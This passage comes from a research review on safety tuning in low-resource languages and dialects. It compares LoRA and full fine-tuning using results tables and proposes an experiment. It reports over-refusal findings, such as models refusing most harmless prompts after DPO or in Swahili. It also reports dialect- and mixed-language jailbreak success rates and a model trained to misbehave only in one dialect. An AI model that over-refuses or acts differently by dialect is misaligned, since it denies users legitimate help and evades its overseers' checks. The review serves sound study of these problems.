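Shen and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which most studies of the language gap don't do. Supervised tuning on the translated safety data reduced the harmful rate in low-resource languages from 80.4% to 70.6% with LoRA and to 70.0% with full fine-tuning. Updating every weight therefore helped barely more than training a small adapter, so low rank can't have been the main obstacle in these languages. They also report that LoRA did not make the tuning less effective and that it preserved general ability better.

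This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods on harmful requests in low-resource languages, but it is a weak test. It used one model from 2023, and neither method made that model safe. Fewer than a third of the answers in low-resource languages were on topic, and the harmful rate excludes the rest. The comparison also didn't vary the rank, so it can't show whether a smaller adapter would have done worse.

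Aziz and colleagues measured the larger gaps, of 24 to 57 points, in finished models and don't report how the developers tuned them. The developers had the hardware to pretrain these models, so they probably updated every weight during safety tuning too. If so, these gaps arose without LoRA.

There is a simple reason to expect a gap under full fine-tuning. Take one weight matrix W and train it by plain gradient descent with step size η. Each training token with input vector xₜ changes the matrix by −η δₜxₜᵀ, where δₜ describes how the loss depends on the matrix's output for that token. To a first approximation, the change in the output for a new input x′ is then:

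ΔWx′ = −η Σ δₜ (xₜ · x′)

Training changes the model's response to a new input only to the extent that the input resembles the training inputs. If the refusal data are in English and a harmful Amharic request produces a vector that only partly resembles the English vectors, the push towards refusal will be weaker, even though training could change every weight. This is only an illustration, because real optimisers rescale these terms and changes in many layers combine. But a weaker push would produce the kind of downward shift in scores that Aziz and colleagues observed.

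LoRA could widen or narrow such a gap, depending on what the r numbers in Ax′ capture. If they mostly capture features specific to English, the Amharic request will receive even less of the correction than under full fine-tuning. If they capture a signal of harm that the languages share, it may receive more.

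## Does safety tuning hold in minority dialects?

Dialects are a cleaner test of safety tuning than low-resource languages because models usually interpret them correctly. If a model refuses a harmful request in standard English but answers it when it is written in African American English, poor comprehension is a less likely explanation. The few experiments on this disagree about how much dialect affects refusals, and none appears to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

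Language models understand dialects well but not perfectly. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (Xiao, Held and colleagues, 2023) used grammatical rules to convert common language tests into five English dialects. The small RoBERTa-base model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative with 92.8% accuracy in African American English and 93.5% in Chicano English, which is grammatically close to standard English. On a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 83.7% and 86.3%, respectively. Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested several newer models on equivalent questions in African American English and West African Pidgin English and found that accuracy dropped notably in one of the two.

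African American English is also rare in pretraining data, although its overlap with standard English partly makes up for this. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found the dialect in only 0.007 to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

Dialect spellings can also make safety tuning less reliable. A model may split a word such as "finna" (about to) into fragments, each represented by a stored vector called an embedding. Standard LoRA updates matrices inside the network but leaves the embeddings frozen, while full fine-tuning can change them. This difference matters mainly when the safety data include the dialect, because full fine-tuning does little to adjust the embeddings of fragments that never appear in training.

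Unfamiliar grammar might also weaken refusals. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that models learn to refuse requests in familiar grammatical forms, especially imperatives. Strengthening an internal feature linked to grammar made models refuse harmful requests in other forms, and suppressing it made them refuse some imperatives less reliably. A dialect's grammar could similarly weaken refusals, even if the model understands every word.

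### Refusals in Singlish

The most detailed study of safety tuning in a dialect concerns Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) started with SEA-Lion, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had adapted to Southeast Asian languages but not explicitly trained for safety. They took toxic and harmless comments from Singaporean internet forums and put them into prompts, such as a request to continue a conversation. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic prompts. All training used LoRA, at rank 128 in the main experiments.

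The study compared supervised training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from individual answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need the paired answers that DPO uses. The test had 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless Singlish prompts. One classifier detected refusals, and another, built for Singlish, detected toxic answers.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic answers to harmful prompts |
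|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| Supervised | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| KTO | 76.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Supervised, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

Supervised training alone taught the model to refuse in Singlish. DPO caused severe over-refusal, probably because only the harmful prompts had pairs of answers, so DPO training included no harmless prompts. KTO caused the same problem when the researchers restricted it to harmful prompts, which suggests that the over-refusal came from the data rather than the algorithm.

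The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction. The larger figure may come from the refusal rate. The toxicity scores also look too high. After supervised training, the model refused 98.5% of harmful prompts, yet the classifier labelled 9.8% of the model's answers toxic. The classifier must therefore have labelled many refusals toxic, possibly because some repeated offensive words from the prompt.

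Before the main experiments, Lim and colleagues tried supervised training at four ranks. They also tested the models on TOXIGEN, a collection of machine-written statements in standard English about minority groups.

| Rank | Harmful Singlish refused | Harmless Singlish refused | Toxic answers, Singlish | Toxic answers, TOXIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.3% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 32 | 96.0% | 2.0% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
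| 64 | 97.6% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 11.1% |
| 128 | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Higher ranks separated harmful from harmless Singlish better. The share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse fell from 6.7% at rank 16 to 1.5% at rank 128. This looks like a capacity limit, but the learning rate could also explain it. The researchers appear to have used the same learning rate at every rank, with α equal to the rank. Under that setup, the theory of Chen and colleagues predicts that the best learning rate is almost three times as high at rank 16 as at rank 128, so the smaller adapters may have learned too slowly.

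The trend also doesn't show that low ranks hurt rare inputs, because the adapter was trained on Singlish, which made standard English the less familiar dialect for it. Toxic answers on TOXIGEN, the standard English test, showed no trend with rank. Supervised training at rank 128 reduced them from 19.5% to 9.8%, and adding KTO reduced them to 5.9%, so the training in Singlish carried over at least partly to standard English. Transfer in the other direction may be harder, since the base model presumably knew standard English better.

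Performance in standard English dropped modestly after supervised training. The model's score on a test of instruction following fell from 78.7 to 71.9, while most of its other scores barely changed. The study didn't include full fine-tuning or test the same harmful prompts in standard English, so its results don't show whether safety tuning works less well in dialect, or whether any such gap is larger with parameter-efficient tuning than with full fine-tuning.

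### Changing only the dialect of a prompt

Haq and Saldías tested whether dialect changes how often two finished models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, refuse requests. They asked the models to respond to 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user claimed to be Black, Singaporean or White, and in others the instruction was written in African American English or Singlish. Stating a Black identity increased refusals, while using either dialect reduced them to nearly zero.

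Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but the sentence openings came from Wikipedia and were mostly harmless, so fewer refusals may mean less over-refusal. The answers to dialect prompts were also closer to the original Wikipedia text, although they were more negative on some sensitive topics. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would answer more requests for dangerous help.

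The dialect prompts also differed from the standard ones in content. The standard instruction asked for a one-sentence response, and both dialect versions added a casual appeal for help. The researchers used only one instruction per dialect, repeating it with every sentence opening. The thousands of responses therefore show the effect of two particular instructions, and other ways of writing the dialects might have had less effect.

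*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), a small set of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, found no such difference. It tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on pairs of prompts in standard and African American English, with ten answers to each prompt. GPT-4o scored how well the answers matched human values, and the scores were nearly identical in both dialects.

A second test used a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice in standard English. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. On most prompts, the model behaved better in African American English than in standard English, so the bad behaviour had only partly carried over to the dialect. Refusals learned in standard English might also carry over only partly, which would make the model less safe in the dialect.

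*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* then trained a model on about 7,000 examples, half with bad advice in response to African American English and half with good advice in response to standard English. The resulting model behaved much worse in African American English on every test prompt. An adapter can evidently learn to respond differently to each dialect when the training examples do. These results are preliminary, since the paper covers one model family and a few prompts that GPT-5.1 translated into the dialect. Some prompts didn't fit the pattern in the second test, and the paper didn't test full fine-tuning.

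### Prejudice that feedback training leaves in place

There is stronger evidence that safety training can work for an explicit cue and fail for a dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model tweets in African American English or standard English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. Some tests used 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

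For each pair, the researchers measured how likely the model was to describe the writer with a given word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The association between a word w and African American English is:

q(w) = (1/n) Σ log [P(w | aᵢ) / P(w | sᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is a prompt containing the i-th tweet in African American English, sᵢ is the same prompt with the standard version, and n is the number of pairs. A positive score means the model associates the word more with African American English. If "lazy" is twice as likely after every tweet in that dialect as after its standard version, its score is log 2, or about 0.69.

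The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

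Hofmann and colleagues estimated the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They rated the traits that each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt mentioned race, but when only the dialect differed, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of feedback training.

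Poor comprehension can't easily explain the remaining prejudice, because larger models predicted text in African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. OpenAI presumably updated every weight when it trained GPT-3.5, so this kind of gap can probably arise without LoRA.

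Newer models show similar prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated African American English less favourably, and the differences generally grew when both versions were presented together. In those side-by-side comparisons, DeepSeek's average rating for articulation was 3.31 out of 5 for standard English and 1.83 for African American English.

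Naming the dialect in the prompt often made these ratings more biased. In the earlier study, however, models described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race. The two results may be compatible, because telling a model that a tweet is in a particular dialect differs from asking it about a racial group.

Kondapally and colleagues then used LoRA to train Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model rated tweets separately, the differences shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, including aggression and rudeness. Side-by-side ratings improved for some traits and worsened for others. The paper also mentions full-model tuning, but its main results come from LoRA, so they don't show whether updating every weight would have worked better.

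In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference-training methods on data about helpful and harmless answers, then repeated DPO with other datasets and with a Mistral model. The models' associations with African American English kept much the same pattern throughout. Translating about 75,000 training examples into the dialect shifted the associations somewhat but didn't remove the pattern.

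All of this training used LoRA, and Barnhart and colleagues suggest that full training might change the biases more. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta trained far more extensively and probably without LoRA, offers a rough comparison. It was still biased, though its associations varied less with how favourable a trait was, and it linked the vast majority of traits, good and bad, to standard English. Because the amount and content of its training also differed, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of LoRA itself.

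### Harmless dialect text flagged as toxic

Safety systems can also fail dialect speakers by blocking harmless text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews 2019 research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In another 2019 study, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

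The people who labelled the training data caused part of the problem. They were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect. A model trained on the original labels would learn the labellers' mistakes no matter how many weights it updated.

Matched prompts can show whether a safety filter treats dialects differently. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audits filters for image generators with the same 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic prompts in each of several English dialects, including African American, Chicano, Singaporean and Indian English.

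Chicano English is a useful case because its grammar is close to that of standard English. If a filter flagged harmless prompts much more often in Chicano English, grammar alone couldn't explain the gap, and the filter might be reacting to particular words. The language model used to translate the prompts refused some of the toxic ones, especially the most graphic, so the audit may not reflect how the filters handle the worst requests. The audit also tested filters rather than a chat model's own refusals.

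Classifier errors can still affect refusals if developers use the classifier to select safety data or score answers during training. Reward models have a similar weakness, although it is milder than the one Shen and colleagues found in low-resource languages. According to Haq and Saldías's summary, *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American English.

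### Adapters for unseen dialects

Small updates can also improve a model's handling of dialects. Xiao and colleagues built HyperLoRA, in which a separate network generates a LoRA adapter from a list of a dialect's grammatical features. Training adjusts the adapter to bring the model's internal representations of dialect sentences closer to those of their standard English versions. Linguists have catalogued the grammatical features of many dialects, so HyperLoRA can produce an adapter for a dialect that was not in its training data.

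HyperLoRA was trained on four dialects and tested on a fifth, using RoBERTa and seven language tests. The average score in African American English rose from 73.0 to 74.7. Nearly all of the gain came from a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the model had scored no better than chance in the dialect. That test's answer key was based on the standard English originals, so the gain may not reflect better understanding.

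Adapters trained on African American English itself helped more, raising the average to about 77.4 and scores on most of the other tests by roughly a point. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, HyperLoRA performed about as well as adapters trained on 250 examples from the target dialect. For African American English, it matched adapters trained on only about 50 examples.

One ordinary LoRA adapter shared by four dialects didn't help with Singlish. The average score fell from 72.1 to 71.3 with the adapter, while HyperLoRA scored 72.5. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between dialects, which one would expect if a small shared update can't serve several groups at once. But the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment didn't test whether a higher rank or full fine-tuning would have avoided it.

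If an adapter makes a model represent a dialect request more like its standard English equivalent, refusals learned in standard English might also apply to the dialect request. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this. They used a model that classifies text rather than answering requests, and the rules they used to generate dialect text changed the grammar but left out much of the vocabulary real speakers use.

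## Does broader training data close the gap?

The most direct way to close a gap between languages is to add safety examples in the languages where a model refuses harmful requests least often. Experiments that do this also provide evidence about whether LoRA's limited capacity contributes to the gap. If refusals learned in some languages carry over to others, many groups can probably share one small update, but if each group needs its own examples, missing data is a more likely explanation for the gap than missing capacity. Most of these experiments report the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower numbers are better.

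### English alone or twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained the same models on different sets of languages. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, then used DPO to teach the models to refuse harmful prompts again. The data contained 2,889 prompts in each of 12 European languages. The training settings include no LoRA options, so the researchers probably updated every weight.

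The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The "lower-resource" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text online than Yoruba or Amharic.

| Training data | Training prompts | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
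| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

For the larger model, English-only training left a gap of about 8 points, and training on all twelve languages nearly closed it. In Slovenian, the harmful share was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after twelve-language training. But the twelve-language dataset was also twelve times as large, and the researchers made three passes through each dataset, so some of the benefit may come from more training rather than more languages.

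The smaller 8B model shows the opposite pattern in the lower-resource languages, where it did better after English-only training than after training on all twelve languages. The paper's text nonetheless describes the twelve-language data as best for both models. Adding English to the other eleven languages also seemed to double the 8B model's failure rate in the lower-resource languages, from 2.9% to 6.0%. There is no obvious reason for this, so differences of a few points may just be variation between runs.

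English-only training also made the smaller model switch languages. Only 47% of its answers to lower-resource prompts were in the language of the prompt, compared with 70% after training on all twelve languages. If it often switched to English, that may have made it refuse more reliably. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language.

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each. For seven of the eleven other languages, training in English reduced harmful answers more than training in the language itself did. In Latvian, the harmful share was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training, although both models answered in Latvian about half the time. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where the model still answered 35.0% of requests harmfully. Examples in a language the model knows well may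 therefore reduce harmful answers in a weaker language more than examples in that language do.

These models had already learned to refuse before other developers removed the behaviour, which makes the task easier than teaching refusal from scratch. Removing a unit direction v from a weight matrix W gives W − vvᵀW. The subtracted term has rank 1, so a rank-1 update to each altered matrix could in principle restore refusal in every language at once. The training seems to have done more than restore the original behaviour, since Meta's own 8B chat model answered 18.5% of harmful requests in the lower-resource languages, a higher share than any retrained version in the table.

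General knowledge scores barely changed, but Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and their training data contained no harmless prompts. They did give the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence. After training on all twelve languages, the 70B model's average correctness score in the lower-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5. Refusals of harmless tasks could explain part of that drop.

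### Languages absent from the training data

*How I Aligned Your Model* covers far more languages and includes harmless prompts. The researchers started with 2,000 harmful English prompts and replaced the harmful words with labelled blanks. They translated the remaining text into 43 other languages and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. This produced pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.

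The full training mix had about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 answers to harmless or borderline prompts, and 1.85 million general instructions. The researchers used supervised training, then DPO on answers sampled from the model itself. The settings, including 128 GPUs and a low learning rate, suggest full fine-tuning. The table shows averages over 60 languages for harmful and harmless prompts, and scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

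| Model and stage | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Harmless prompts refused | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, original | 10.3% | 10.3% | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| After supervised training | 3.0% | 13.4% | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| After DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 21.5% | 2.7% | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| After supervised training | 4.3% | 28.4% | 60.6 | 75.6 |
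| After DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 15.9% | 4.5% | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| After supervised training | 1.7% | 14.1% | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| After DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 63.6 | 68.5 |

Supervised training made all three models much safer but increased over-refusal, which DPO then reduced. The DPO pairs probably explain the reduction, because harmless prompts outnumbered harmful ones by about ten to one in the Apertus set. The loss in mathematics may come mostly from the general instructions in the training mix. A newer Apertus base model scored 67.6 before this training, 66.8 after training on the safety data alone, and 58.0 after training on the full mix.

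Sixteen of the test languages were missing from the training data, but the models improved almost as much in these as in the languages they had trained on. For languages other than English, the table gives the share of harmful prompts that the models answered harmfully before and after both stages of training.

| Model | Trained languages | Untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
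| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Several untrained languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is closely related to Croatian and Serbian. That can't fully explain the improvement, because Apertus's harmful share also fell from 13.7% to less than 2% in both Basque and Georgian, which have no close relatives in the training data.

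The average also includes two languages in which training helped Apertus much less. The harmful share fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. Without these two, the average for untrained languages would be about 1.4%, close to the figure for trained ones. Apertus did improve in the three African languages it was trained on, including Yoruba (from 26.7% to 1.2%) and Amharic (from 31.8% to 1.3%). Training examples in a language therefore seem to matter most where a model is weakest.

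Broader training data doesn't always help, even in the languages it covers. Olmo had also trained on Amharic, but the harmful share of its Amharic responses rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The original model may have written Amharic too poorly to give harmful help, then learned to write it better.

Over-refusal also differed by language. After both stages, Olmo refused 10.1% of harmless prompts in English, about the same as before. In Swahili, it refused 45.1%, up from 0.3%, while its harmful share fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, so the safety gain came partly from over-refusal. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some refusals were probably reasonable, but that can't easily explain such a large gap between the languages.

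The before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much the models gained from training on 44 languages, because it lacks a version trained only on English. Another result suggests that fewer languages might be enough. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the twelve European languages from Krasnodębska and colleagues gave no harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, compared with 4.3% for the original Llama and 1.7% for the version trained on 44 languages. But a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost everything in those languages.

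### The same languages, different training

A different training method can change how far refusals spread, even with the same languages in the data. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used one model as both teacher and student. The student sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy, sees the same request together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's, by minimising:

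average over t of w̃ₜ · KL(p_S(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_T(· | x, x_en, C, y₍<t₎))

Here x is the request, x_en is its English version, C is the instruction, and y₍<t₎ is the answer so far. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities p_S for the next token are from the teacher's, p_T. The weight w̃ₜ is larger where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability. The method needs translated requests but no written refusals, because the model generates them itself.

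The researchers updated every weight and trained on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They compared their method with others, using the same amount of training data and searching the same learning rates for each. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Of the four languages shown, only Bengali was in the training data.

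| Training | Bengali | Korean | Javanese | Swahili | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 17.5% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 48.2 |
| Supervised | 1.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 50.8% | 17.7 |
| DPO | 1.6% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 41.5 |
| Self-distillation | 2.2% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 48.2 |

All three methods worked well in Korean and Javanese without any examples in those languages. In Swahili, the model answered more than half of the prompts badly after supervised training or DPO, but only 4.1% badly after self-distillation. All three methods could update every weight and used the same training languages, so neither a rank limit nor the choice of languages explains the difference.

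The percentages count invalid answers as failures, which matters most for Qwen3 8B. With one version of self-distillation, that model failed on 63.8% of Swahili prompts, but only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe, and the other failures were invalid answers. More safety data would do little to help a model that can barely write Swahili.

Qin and colleagues also report stable scores in mathematics after self-distillation. Their main tests don't measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Supervised training lowered Llama's multiple-choice knowledge score below chance, so that model had either lost much of its general ability or stopped answering the questions properly.

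Results with smaller models are less encouraging. Wu and Brandao (2026) compared English-only supervised training with bilingual English and Italian training on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian was not a reliable fix, as bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Changing the prompt was generally effective. Italian has plenty of text online, so even a well-resourced language can gain little from safety examples in that language.

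### What transfer implies about rank

Models learned to refuse in Basque, Georgian, Korean and Javanese without training examples in those languages. This suggests that many languages need largely the same correction, which even a low-rank update could provide. The evidence about low-rank updates is indirect, because the experiments either updated every weight or probably did. Full fine-tuning might have worked through many small changes that a low-rank adapter couldn't reproduce.

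A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes CultureGuard, a safety classifier trained with LoRA on 386,000 examples in nine languages, which also worked in languages it had not been trained on. This shows that LoRA can train a model to recognise harm across languages, but because a classifier only labels requests, it doesn't show that LoRA can make a chat model refuse them.

The review also covers work by Max Zhang and colleagues, who used LoRA to teach open models to copy refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Resistance to jailbreaks improved in both high- and low-resource languages, but only after they filtered out ambiguous refusals. With the unfiltered data, jailbreak success rose by as much as 16.6 points. A developer who saw only the unfiltered result might have blamed LoRA for a problem caused by the training data.

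Apertus's failures in Zulu and Hausa point to missing data. The model improved greatly in the African languages that had training examples, and if the researchers did update every weight, no rank limit was involved. Shen and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same ten languages gave almost the same result in low-resource languages, which also fits this explanation.

Missing data and missing capacity can still occur together. Suppose Zulu needs its own correction. With English data alone, LoRA and full fine-tuning would both fail in Zulu, and the difference in gaps would be close to zero. If the developer then added Zulu examples, full fine-tuning could learn the correction, but a very small adapter might not have room for it. LoRA's disadvantage would therefore appear only after the data improved. No published study appears to have tested this possibility by varying rank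 and language coverage together.

Oppong and colleagues argue that broader language coverage isn't enough without a better understanding of how models represent harm in different languages and cultures. Olmo's results in Amharic support this argument. But the large improvements in Yoruba and Amharic on Apertus show that broader coverage can help a great deal even without that understanding.

### What a developer can change

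Adding training examples from rare groups is the best-supported approach, although the benefit varies between models. The results for Apertus suggest starting with the languages in which a model still fails tests after training on other languages. In a Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, so quality can matter more than quantity. Both the new data and the tests should include harmless prompts in the same languages. If the tests leave them out, a result like Olmo's in Swahili will look like a success.

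A group-weighted loss multiplies the loss on rare examples to give them more influence on training. Repeating each Zulu example ten times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it ten times the weight, and neither adds variety to the data. Correcting for class frequency helped rare classes in image models, but none of the experiments above weights refusals by language. Self-distillation doesn't either. It weights some tokens in an answer more than others, and the researchers rescale these weights so that every answer has the same average weight.

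Raising the rank adds few trainable parameters, since even a rank-64 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has only about 3% as many as the matrix itself. The evidence that this helps rare inputs is weak. Refusals in Singlish improved as rank increased, but the learning rate may explain that, and the fairness studies found no consistent relationship between rank and the gaps between groups. A developer who changes the rank should also retune the learning rate. Strong evidence supports tuning the learning rate for LoRA in general, but its effect on refusals in rare languages has not been tested directly.

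Some multilingual evidence suggests that the choice of which weights to adapt matters. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traces sparse "safety pathways" that run across a model's layers and that its safety in a given language depends on. Models were safer in lower-resource languages that shared more pathways with high-resource ones, and masking the shared pathways reduced safety more in those languages. On both models tested, concentrating training updates on these pathways gave the lowest average rate of harmful answers among the methods compared. The training data also paired each high-resource example with a translation, so some of the gain may come from the data.

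Separate adapters for each group would stop groups from competing for the same few directions. Adapters for individual dialects have improved language understanding, but no one seems to have run a comparable test for refusals. Training each adapter only on its own group's examples could lose useful transfer between groups, since English examples protected Latvian speakers better than Latvian ones did. A shared safety adapter with small additions for particular languages might avoid this problem.

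The system would also have to identify the language or dialect before choosing an adapter, which is difficult when people mix languages in one message. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safety training up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40%. People in much of Africa ordinarily mix languages when they speak, so the people separate adapters are meant to protect may often write messages that no single adapter fits.

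## How could the question be tested directly?

A direct test would train copies of one model to refuse harmful requests, varying only the tuning method and the amount of safety data from a rare group. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained two 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 random seeds per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA. When they used the same search to choose each method's learning rate on one of the models, the two methods were equivalent within a margin fixed in advance.

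That study used only rank 16 and didn't compare common with rare inputs. Labelling a prompt as unsafe also differs from refusing to answer it. But many of the study's controls would suit an experiment on refusals.

### One model, twenty combinations

The experiment would start from a pretrained model without safety tuning. Such a model doesn't reliably answer questions, so the researchers would first train it on ordinary instructions, after removing any refusals from the data. Every later run would start from this instruction-tuned model. Otherwise, each adapter would have to learn both conversation and refusal, which could use up the capacity of the smallest ones.

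The researchers would then apply safety tuning with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 1, 8, 64 and 256. For each of these five methods, the rare group would supply 0%, 1%, 5% or 50% of the safety data, which gives 20 combinations. With ten seeds each, the experiment would need 200 runs, plus the learning-rate searches.

The total amount of data should stay the same while the rare group's share changes. Of 2,000 harmful prompts, the rare group would contribute 0, 20, 100 or 1,000. An equal number of harmless prompts would have the same mix of groups, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a dialect or language as a sign that a prompt is harmful. The rare examples should all be different, since Feng and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples.

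The wording of the refusals should also be the same for every method. When Alderete and colleagues trained LoRA models to give a one-sentence reason after each verdict, accuracy rose by 4.0 points, but an empty sentence of the same length didn't help. They also found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts in their dataset appeared in the training data. In a multilingual experiment, researchers would have to check for translations too, since a Swahili test prompt isn't new if the model has trained on its English original.

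The best rare group to start with is a language or dialect that the model understands well. Repeating the experiment with a low-resource language would then show how much the model's comprehension matters, but it would take another 200 runs.

### Tuning each method fairly

LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and the best rate also depends on the rank. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the best rates found in a search on mathematics data with a standard optimiser were 0.001 at rank 2, 0.0005 at rank 8 and 0.00007 at rank 512.

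Chen and colleagues predict that the best learning rate stays constant if the adapter's multiplier shrinks in proportion as the rank grows. But the smallest ranks in their experiments did not follow this prediction, so a separate search at each rank is still safer. To save computing time, the researchers could fix the batch size at a small or medium value, since Lee and colleagues found that tuning it matters much less than tuning the learning rate.

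The search should use only common prompts, both harmful and harmless. Choosing the rate that works best on rare prompts would hide the problem under study, because a developer who doesn't test rare prompts couldn't make that choice.

The models also need to refuse common harmful prompts equally often. Ding and colleagues raised the rank on some tasks until LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but a study that compares ranks can't do that. Researchers could instead save each model at many points during training and select the first version that refuses 90% of common harmful prompts in a validation set. They should also limit refusals of harmless prompts. If rank-1 adapters never reach 90%, that would also be worth reporting.

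A second measurement, after much longer training, would show whether any remaining difference is only a delay.

### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations for poor refusal on rare inputs predict different patterns:

| Explanation | No rare examples | More rare examples | Much longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little rank | Methods may fail equally | Full fine-tuning improves more than low-rank LoRA | LoRA's disadvantage remains |
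| Too little training | Slower-learning methods have wider gaps | Gaps narrow as rare examples gain influence | LoRA's disadvantage disappears |
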